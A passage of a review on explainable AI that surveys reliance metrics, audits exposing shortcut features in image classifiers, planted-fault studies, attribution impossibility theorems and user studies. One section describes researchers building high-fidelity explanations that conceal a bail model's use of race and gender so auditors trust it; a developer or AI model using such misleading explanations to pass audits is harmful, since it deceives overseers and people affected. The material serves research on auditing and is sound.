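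| | No explanation | Persuasive | Revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right prediction (of 20) | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Kept a right answer (of 12) | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| RAIR | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| RSR | 83% | 42% | 92% |

The ratios clearly show the effect of the persuasive explanations, since RAIR doubled and RSR halved. But they greatly understate the benefit of the revealing explanations. RSR counts only one of the 6 wrong acceptances that those explanations prevented. The other 5 were shared mistakes, which Schemmer and colleagues exclude because they regard correcting them as collaboration rather than reliance. That is a reasonable definition of reliance, but it is a serious omission for anyone studying whether explanations expose wrong predictions, because users who have made the same mistake as the AI most need the explanation to reveal it.

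A high RSR can also be misleading. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answers. About half of them also saw the words LIME identified as important. Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, but RSR did not change significantly (71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them). Average trust hardly changed either (4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, on a seven-point scale).

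Without explanations, people switched to right advice in 30% of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 28%. Using these averages as H and F gives a d′ of only 0.04. People kept their right answers mainly because they rarely switched at all, though Schemmer and colleagues interpret the RSR of 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, d′ rises to about 0.23, which is still low. Even this improvement is uncertain, because the data would also fit a fall in RSR as large as the rise in RAIR.

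Berger and colleagues calculate d′ and c from disagreements in the same way. Across ten datasets, people adopted the AI's advice in 34% of the disagreements in which it was right and 20% of those in which it was wrong. These figures give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong and a strong tendency to keep their own answers. Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 groups who saw explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall increase in discrimination among them.

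People can have a positive c for disagreements and still accept most predictions. In the invented example, users without explanations have a c of 0.61 for disagreements but −0.52 for all predictions, because they already agree with most of the AI's predictions. Two studies can therefore report opposite biases for the same behaviour if one counts only disagreements and the other counts all predictions.

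### How a study's design affects its results

The share of wrong predictions can determine whether an explanation seems to help. If the model in the example had been right only half the time and users had kept the same H and F, the persuasive explanations would have lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 60% instead of raising it by 3 points. They raise accuracy only if the model is right more than about 71% of the time.

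Researchers often increase the share of wrong predictions on purpose, because a good model makes too few mistakes to study. Schemmer and colleagues' model was right 86% of the time, so 16 randomly chosen reviews would have included only about two wrong predictions. They chose 8 reviews that the model got right and 8 that it got wrong. This let them measure reactions to wrong advice more precisely, but participants saw an AI that was right only half the time. Anyone who noticed might have become more suspicious than they would have been with randomly chosen reviews. If users do not react to the higher error rate, a researcher can estimate accuracy in normal use by combining H and F with the model's real accuracy.

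Asking people for a first answer may also change how they use the prediction. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used this two-step procedure, at least in part. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that answering alone first may reduce over-reliance, and that people may become anchored to their first answer. People in these experiments may therefore resist wrong predictions better than they would if they saw the prediction immediately. Researchers could instead have a separate group do the task alone, and use its answers to estimate what the other users would have answered without the prediction. This leaves the task unchanged, but the estimates will sometimes be wrong.

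The results also depend on how well people can do the task without the AI, because an explanation adds little if people find the task easy or know too little to judge the reasons it gives. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants' first answers were right only about 55% of the time. Specialists might have used the same highlighting better, but Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices.

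Davis and colleagues recommend comparing people who see predictions and explanations with people who see only predictions, and measuring how well people and the model each do alone. They describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which participants identified trees from a picture of a single leaf. Participants who saw only the model's predictions were about as accurate as the model, which suggests that they accepted almost all of them. Those who also saw explanations did better than the model, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

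Users can do better than the model even if an explanation hasn't improved their discrimination, as the users with persuasive explanations did in the example, by one point. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more demanding benchmark, the performance of someone who combines her own first answer with the AI's in the best possible way. In the example, the AI is right in 20 of the 32 disagreements, so a user who knows only the two answers should always accept the prediction, and she would score 80%. To do better, she needs other information, such as how sure she was of her first answer or what the explanation shows.

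Researchers also need to vary explanation quality separately from prediction quality. If every wrong prediction in a study comes with a bad explanation, users can do well by rejecting every prediction with a bad explanation. The same rule would lead them to accept the wrong label "electric guitar" because the highlighted fretboard looks sensible, and to reject the correct label on the man with the bicycle. Pairing both right and wrong predictions with good and bad explanations would show whether users rely on this rule. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that extends RAIR and RSR to cases where the explanation is wrong but the prediction is right, or the reverse.

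It also helps to compare real explanations with ones that contain no information. In the hotel review experiment that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, one group saw predictions with random heatmaps, and a trial in which people guessed ages from photographs also included random explanations. If random highlighting raises acceptance as much as real highlighting does, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to what it shows about the model.

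## Finding unknown faults in a model, and how explanations can hide them

Ribeiro and colleagues knew that their wolf classifier relied on snow because they had trained it to. An auditor of a real model does not know whether it has a fault or what the fault would look like. She has to notice it among explanations that mostly look sensible, and she may never look at the images that would reveal it. Researchers have found real faults by reading explanations, but experiments with planted faults suggest that finding them is much harder when the auditor does not know what to look for.

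### Audits that found real faults

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both recognised horses very accurately.

The researchers explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a form of feature attribution. LRP starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the layers. At each step it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it:

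Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share that neuron j has received, and zᵢⱼ is how much neuron i contributed to neuron j. At the end every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the model's output.

The neural network's heatmaps marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps marked the lower left corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small text tag there naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags before. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his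 trainer's reactions.

Reading heatmaps one at a time is too slow for a large dataset, so the researchers also developed a method for grouping them, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. Spectral clustering then links each heatmap to the ones most like it and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links indicate how many groups there are, because a large gap between one eigenvalue and the next suggests well-separated groups. A person then looks at only a few heatmaps from each group.

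SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs into four groups. The heatmaps marked a horse and rider in one group, wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the source tag in the last two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. The single fault appeared as two groups because the tag's position differed, so SpRAy would probably have more trouble with a spurious signal that can appear anywhere in the picture.

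SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the borders of other photographs. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspected, at least to experts with a tool for sorting through them.

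Such faults can be more dangerous in medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The training data had combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive X-rays from negative ones.

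The networks' heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but often marked the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, or the letters that label the left or right side of the body. To test whether the letters affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. Putting the positive X-ray's letter on the negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse lowered them. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.

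In this case, the drop in performance at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped identify the cause. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at other hospitals can miss a fault if the same shortcut works there too. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either source. If men were more likely to test positive in both places, a network could exploit this and still pass the test. A heatmap might not help much either, since signs of a patient's sex are spread across the chest and harder to recognise than a letter in the corner.

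Researchers can also test a dataset for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses a separate detector for each shortcut and checks whether that detector can tell a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones better than chance. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This method can help rule out only the shortcuts that researchers think to test for.

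A fault can spread if it is in a component that many models share. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn from data without task labels. Developers use such models to convert images into lists of numbers, then train their own classifiers on the numbers. The researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on one of these models, PubMedCLIP. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the positive and negative classes, but it labelled 40% of the negative X-rays from publications and websites as positive.

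To find out why, they used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that scores pairs of regions, one from each of two images, to explain why a model treats the images as similar. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both. CLIP, a general-purpose image model, had a related fault. It treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers inserted the logo into every test photograph, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

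Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a simple model for factory inspection, which flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much from photographs of sound products. Its heatmaps mostly marked the defects, with some weight on the background. They then split the explanation by spatial frequency, which separates fine detail from coarse shapes, and found that the background's contribution came mostly from very fine detail, which depended on how the software had resized the photographs. With a better resizing method, which smooths this detail away, the model missed 26% of defects instead of 4%. Someone who saw only the ordinary heatmaps would probably have been reassured, because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relied on but not whether it relied on fine detail there.

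### Planting faults and looking for them

These audits succeeded, and most were done by researchers who had developed the explanation methods themselves. They don't show how often an audit misses a fault, which is hard to know unless someone has planted the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in three kinds of image classifier. One estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, one graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, and one recognised ten breeds of dog.

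To plant a fault, the researchers contaminated the training set by adding a spurious signal to the images of one class. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other signals were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They then confirmed that the model had learned the signal by calculating a spurious score:

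Spurious score = P(model predicts the contaminated class once the signal is added | it predicted another class before)

Suppose there are 200 untagged X-rays that the model does not label "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 180 of the labels to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. This check matters because researchers need to know what the model relies on to test explanations of it.

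The researchers tested four types of feature attribution. Gradient measures how much the prediction changes when each pixel changes slightly, and SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backprop also works backwards from the prediction but discards negative signals on the way. Three measures then compare the resulting heatmaps:

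- **Known signal detection** compares a spurious model's heatmap of an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares a spurious model's heatmap with a normal model's, using an image without the signal. A high score is bad because the faulty model looks like a sound one.
- **False alarm** compares a normal model's heatmap with a spurious model's, using an image that contains the signal. A high score is bad because the sound model looks like a faulty one.

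The scores are SSIM values, which measure how similar two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tag:** known signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| **Tag:** cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
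| **Tag:** false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| **Blur:** known signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| **Blur:** cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| **Blur:** false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps are fairly good at confirming an auditor's suspicion of the tag when she looks at tagged images. Across all three tasks, known signal detection ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. The heatmaps therefore did not clearly mark the blurred background even when it was the reason for the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues report that results for stripes were similar to those for the tag, but do not give the three measures for stripes.

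The blur result is less certain than it looks. An appendix gives more scores for the hand X-rays under labels that the paper does not define. One label seems to refer to the same comparison as known signal detection, but the blur scores under it range from 0.49 to 0.92. Adebayo and colleagues do cite other support for the general conclusion, a study by Zhou and colleagues that also found feature attributions ineffective for signals that are not visible.

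### Do the similarity scores support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps do not reveal a fault when the auditor sees only images without the signal, but their own scale does not support this well. For Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the nine tag scores across the three tasks range from 0.32 to 0.42, and seven of them count as weak similarity, as do all nine blur scores. The spurious models' heatmaps therefore looked quite different from the normal models' heatmaps, which by the measure's definition should have been a reason for concern. Only Guided Backprop, with scores from 0.64 to 0.75, produced similar heatmaps for the two kinds of model.

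The conclusion may still be right. Heatmaps are noisy, and two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce heatmaps that are only weakly similar. The researchers trained five models of each kind, so they could have measured this, but they do not report doing so. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the low scores reflect the fault or ordinary variation. An auditor also usually has no normal model to compare with. Even with one, she couldn't infer from a difference between two heatmaps of an untagged hand that one model relied on a tag.

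A person's chances of finding an unknown fault depend heavily on which images they examine. Many of the horse photographs had the source tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could see it highlighted in the heatmaps. If their sample had included no tagged photographs, they would have had to infer the fault from heatmaps of photographs without the tag.

The other kinds of explanation in the experiment have a similar limitation. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only the concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. A method that finds concepts automatically by dividing images into segments isolated the tag in only 25%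 of the images they tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction, returned more tagged images when the test image was tagged and the model was spurious. This could alert an auditor who thought to choose a tagged test image. A common check on these rankings is whether the top training images share the test image's class, but spurious models did better on this check than normal ones. Someone relying on it might have become more confident in a faulty model.

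### Two hundred people judge the models

The same paper includes a user study, which is better evidence about auditors than the similarity scores. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

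| | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the spurious model conclusively. This fits the median rating of 3, the middle of the scale. But people without explanations gave the same model a 4, and the paper marks all three lower ratings as statistically significant. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated the spurious model a point below the normal one, which suggests they could distinguish the two to some extent. Those who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, which looks more like general caution.

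Only the TCAV users who had received a warning gave the faulty model a median rating as low as 2. The warning also lowered their rating of the normal model by a point, so the gap between the two models was one point with or without it. At least in these medians, the warning made users more suspicious of both models but no better at telling them apart.

These one-point differences are all weak evidence. People who were warned but saw no explanations rated the spurious model a point higher than the normal one, although they had no good reason to prefer it. Overall, the study is consistent with a small benefit from explanations when the fault is unknown, but it gives little reason to rely on them to find the fault.

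### False alarms

An auditor can also see a fault that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from the normal models, which had learned to ignore the tag, with the ideal heatmap for a model that relies entirely on it. The similarity scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. With Gradient on the dog photographs, the normal models scored 0.76 and the spurious models 0.71, so an auditor who judged by this similarity would have been slightly more suspicious of the normal models.

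SSIM may exaggerate the problem. The ideal heatmap is blank except for the tag, so large blank areas raise a heatmap's score wherever its marks are. But some methods seem prone to marking conspicuous objects. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations from methods like Guided Backprop did not depend on what the network's higher layers had learned. Such a method could mark a sharp black tag whether or not the model uses it. In this experiment, Guided Backprop had the highest scores for both known signal detection on the tag and false alarms.

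A marked tag is therefore a reason to test the model rather than to reject it. A simple test, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used, is to cut out the tag and run the model again to see whether the prediction depends on it.

### What the impossibility theorems imply

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no amount of care in reading the scores can completely solve this problem for some popular methods. Their main result applies to methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. A method is complete if its scores φⱼ always add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction on a set of baseline inputs:

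Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

It is linear if, whenever the model just adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would have got alone.

These properties make a score depend on how the model behaves far from the input, even though they sound desirable. For example, two models might each use only one feature, the brightness of a watermark on a scale from 0 to 1. The watermark's brightness is 0.5 in the image and 0 (black) in the baseline. Model A predicts 0.2 at 0 and 0.8 at any brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. Its score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although small changes in brightness don't affect its prediction. Model B predicts 0.8 at both 0 and 0.5, so its score is 0, even though its prediction rises steeply just above 0.5.

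Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who looks at the scores and decides whether the model is sensitive to a feature near its current value. The sensitivity of her decision rule is the lowest rate at which it detects dependence, over all models that depend on the feature. Its specificity is the lowest rate at which it clears a model, over all models that do not. For any rule she might choose,

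specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gets 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof constructs pairs of models that receive the same score for a feature but differ in the property she is asking about.

This result concerns the worst case over a class of models rich enough to include many neural networks. SHAP still gives the right answer for some models, including linear ones. The result does not cover LIME or plain gradients, and the researchers prove that gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes to a feature. But failures also occur in models that are not contrived. For one family of very simple curves, the researchers show that the sign of the score does not match a feature's local effect at least a quarter of the time.

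They also ran experiments with neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of them. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was about as good as guessing on images. The image results are weaker evidence about finding a hospital tag, because the researchers asked about single pixels, and a single pixel rarely has much effect on an image classifier's output.

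*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that feature attributions fail even for very simple functions that involve a group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead changing the feature and running the model repeatedly. They assume that the prediction cannot change faster than the feature does. Their formula implies that if a 5% change in one feature can change the prediction by more than 1%, five random trials would detect this at least 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%.

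This gives a user a reliable way to check a suspicion, but she still has to decide which features to change, and an explanation might help her choose. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a SHAP score as the answer. The heatmaps in the audits were useful largely because the researchers then edited the images.

### Explanations that match the model and hide its fault

An explanation can hide a fault even if it reproduces the model's predictions almost perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, showed this with a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants, each described by 37 features. The researchers first asked 47 law students which features such a model should and should not use. The students most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court,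 and all of them objected to it using race and gender.

The researchers then built a model out of if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They also generated three other sets of rules to explain the model, choosing which of these features each explanation would contain. They measured each explanation's fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same prediction as the model. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

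| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the differences are too large to dismiss. If 9.1% means 1 student of 11 and 70% means 7 of 10, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.008. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but this did not prevent the effect.

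Such explanations are possible because features are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani mention that a postcode can stand in for race, so rules that use postcodes may predict nearly the same outcomes as rules that use race. They prove with a simple example that an explanation can hide a forbidden feature completely. Suppose an acceptable feature, x₁, always has the same value as a forbidden one, x₂, and the model predicts 1 whenever x₂ is at least zero. An explanation that applies the same rule to x₁ will match every prediction without mentioning x₂. Its fidelity is 100%, but it is not faithful, because the model didn't use x₁.

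High fidelity on real data is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A better test would separate the correlated features, for instance by changing only a defendant's recorded race. In the example, changing x₂ alone would change the model's prediction but not the explanation's.

The researchers chose these explanations deliberately, as a company with something to hide might, but an honest developer could produce one by accident. If several sets of rules fit the model about equally well, a program may happen to return one that leaves out race.

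Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting users question the model. Six other students could ask for different explanations, such as one showing how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well this works. Questioning the model also helps most when the user already suspects the right feature. A law student would naturally ask about race, but few people would think to ask about the padding around a photograph.

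### Inspecting the features inside a network

Some newer methods look for faults in the network's internal activity rather than in its inputs and outputs. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can describe many of these features in words. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, human evaluators have found these features far easier to interpret than neurons.

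*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses such features to trace how a language model reaches an output, producing a graph of the features that influenced the output and their effects on each other. In the paper's SHIFT procedure, a person reads through the features behind a classifier's predictions and switches off any that she considers irrelevant to the task. The review gives the example of a classifier that infers someone's profession from a text and relies partly on gender. The person might remove a feature that responds to feminine pronouns, so that the classifier depends less on gender when choosing between "doctor" and "nurse". The paper reports that removing features this way was significantly more effective than a similar method that removed neurons, even though the neuron method had an unfair advantage.

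Kauffmann and colleagues tried a related repair on CLIP, removing the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. They already knew from the explanations that text was the problem.

SHIFT requires less of the auditor than TCAV because she doesn't have to think of gender in advance. She only needs to recognise that a feature for feminine pronouns shouldn't affect a judgement about someone's profession. A feature might also represent something that a heatmap shows badly, such as a blurred background. But gender bias, like the snow behind the wolves, is a well-known fault with an everyday name, so success in removing it is limited evidence that people would recognise a less familiar one.

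Faults are also harder to recognise when nobody has specified what the model should do. *Sparse Feature Circuits* includes an automated procedure that groups a language model's predictions into thousands of narrow behaviours and produces a graph for each. Like SpRAy, the procedure can direct an auditor to behaviour she would not have thought to examine. Many of these behaviours have no clear right or wrong answer, so she may understand every feature in a graph and still not know whether any of them is a fault.

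## What user studies find when a single prediction is wrong

A person who uses a model at work usually has to accept or reject a single prediction, shown with its explanation, and rarely audits the model itself. In most experiments that test this situation, highlighting, heatmaps and prototypes did not help people reject wrong predictions, and in some, people accepted more wrong predictions with explanations than without them. Many of the experiments showed each participant only a few wrong predictions, so a null result is often weak evidence that explanations don't help.

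### Good and bad heatmaps for the same predictions

If an explanation is to put people off a prediction, they have to react when it looks bad. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested whether they do. The researchers asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. One group guessed alone. Another also saw the guesses of a neural network that was about as good at the task as people are, and three more groups saw those guesses with a heatmap:

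- **Sound maps** were Integrated Gradients explanations of the network itself. They mostly marked the area around the eyes and lines on the face.
- **Spurious maps** came from a different network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- **Random maps** marked an area away from the face and had nothing to do with any network.

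All three kinds of map accompanied the same network's guesses, so only the explanations varied in quality. Chu and colleagues measured reliance, which they call trust, as the distance in years between a person's guess and the network's. The table shows how much each kind of map changed that distance compared with seeing the network's guess alone, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means people stayed further from the network's guess. A guess counted as accurate if its error was below 8.65 years, the average error for people and the network together.

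| | Sound maps | Spurious maps | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All photographs** | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) |
| **Network inaccurate, person accurate** | 0.1 (−1.1 to 1.5) | 0.7 (−0.4 to 1.9) | 1.0 (0.1 to 2.4) |
| **Network inaccurate, person inaccurate** | 0.1 (−1.5 to 1.6) | 1.0 (−0.3 to 2.1) | 1.4 (−0.2 to 2.6) |
| **Network accurate, person accurate** | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.5) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.7) | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.4) |
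| **Network accurate, person inaccurate** | −1.1 (−2.7 to 1.0) | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.5) | 0.4 (−1.5 to 2.2) |

None of these effects was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and they conclude that faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust. The intervals make an average effect of two years unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Across all photographs, random maps could have kept people up to 1.5 years further from the network's guess, and spurious maps up to 1.2 years. An effect of 1.5 years would increase the baseline distance of 3.7 years in the researchers' statistical model by about 40%.

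When the network was inaccurate, all four estimates for faulty maps were positive, and one of their intervals excluded zero. People may have discounted some of the network's bad guesses when the maps were faulty too. The evidence is only suggestive, partly because of how the researchers divided the data. If they sorted people by their own guesses during the experiment, as the paper's wording suggests, someone who followed a network's guess that was ten years off would have been placed in the "inaccurate" row because she followed it.

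The faulty maps accompanied accurate and inaccurate guesses alike, so a person who took them seriously should have moved away from both. Even a strong reaction to them would therefore not have meant that they helped people identify wrong predictions. The sound maps are more relevant here, and they hardly changed how closely people followed inaccurate guesses (0.1 years in both rows), although the intervals are wide. None of the maps clearly protected people who would have guessed well by themselves. When the network's guess was far off, seeing it increased these people's error by an estimated 1.1 years without a map, 1.1 with sound maps, 1.2 with spurious maps and 0.8 with random maps.

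Some participants noticed the bad maps and used the predictions anyway. One person who had seen random maps wrote that the model recognised the face poorly but that the ages sounded mostly correct, so they "sort of went with it". Participants also rated how clear and reasonable the explanations were, giving the random maps 4.7 out of 7 and the sound ones 5.4.

### Highlighting that makes wrong predictions more convincing

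In the age trial, sound explanations made little difference to reliance on wrong predictions, but two experiments on text suggest that they can increase it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked crowd workers to judge whether reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. Some read 50 beer reviews and others 50 book reviews, and a classifier judged 42 of each 50 correctly. Everyone who had the classifier's help saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw the phrases that LIME identified as the strongest evidence for the prediction. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after every review whether they had answered correctly.

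Overall accuracy on the beer reviews was 89% without highlighting and 88% with it, not a significant difference. But highlighting led people to accept more of the classifier's predictions, right or wrong, so they answered more accurately when the classifier was right and less accurately when it was wrong. A one-point gain on the 42 right predictions is enough to cancel a five-point loss on the 8 wrong ones. The researchers saw the same pattern in a third task, questions from a law school admission test, where the explanations were short arguments that one of them had written.

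Highlighting had the opposite effect on the book reviews, improving people's accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. If this means percentage points, each person caught 0.4 more of the eight wrong predictions on average. This is one of the few positive results for wrong predictions, but everyone in the condition saw the same eight reviews. The harmful result on the beer reviews also rests on eight reviews. Adding more participants would make such estimates look more precise without showing whether they hold for other reviews.

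Unfaithful explanations probably do not cause all of the harm. In a smaller pilot with 50 people per condition, Bansal and colleagues used a logistic regression and highlighted words by the model's own weights, so the highlighting did not depend on an approximation like LIME's. As before, explaining the predicted class slightly improved participants' performance when the prediction was right and reduced it when the prediction was wrong.

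The comparison group in the main experiment already had a useful warning, the classifier's confidence score. The classifier got 7 of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident wrong, but only 1 of the other 25. Someone who thought harder about the low-confidence reviews could have caught nearly all the errors without highlighting. The experiment therefore measured what highlighting adds to a good confidence score, and highlighting might have added more to a prediction shown alone.

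In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a classifier's help. The three classifiers had accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The worst was a copy of the best, trained with the two labels swapped. For each classifier, one group saw the four words that had most influenced the prediction highlighted, another saw four random words highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting. The influential words were faithful in that a classifier given only those four words nearly always made the same prediction as for the whole tweet.

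The table gives the share of opportunities in which people switched to the classifier's label.

| Classifier | Switched to | No highlighting | Random words | Influential words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **97% accurate** | a right label | 26% | 19% | 32% |
| | a wrong label | 6% | 17% | 36% |
| **76% accurate** | a right label | 33% | 19% | 27% |
| | a wrong label | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| **3% accurate** | a right label | 33% | 25% | 17% |
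| | a wrong label | 9% | 7% | 7% |

With the best classifier, faithful highlighting affected people's responses much more when the prediction was wrong than when it was right. People who saw the highlighting gave up a correct answer for a wrong label in 36% of cases, six times as often as people who didn't, and the researchers report that this difference was significant. Yet they also reported less trust in the classifier (2.7 versus 3.0 on a five-point scale), so someone who looked only at the questionnaire would have concluded that highlighting made them more cautious.

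This result is based on small numbers. The 286 valid participants were split into nine groups of about 32, and those who saw the best classifier's predictions had only one chance each to switch to a wrong label. If about 30 people in each group had that chance, the percentages amount to roughly 11 people against 2. Participants who saw the 76% classifier's predictions each encountered three or four mistakes, so their results are better evidence about repeated errors, and they show no sign that highlighting affected switches to wrong labels.

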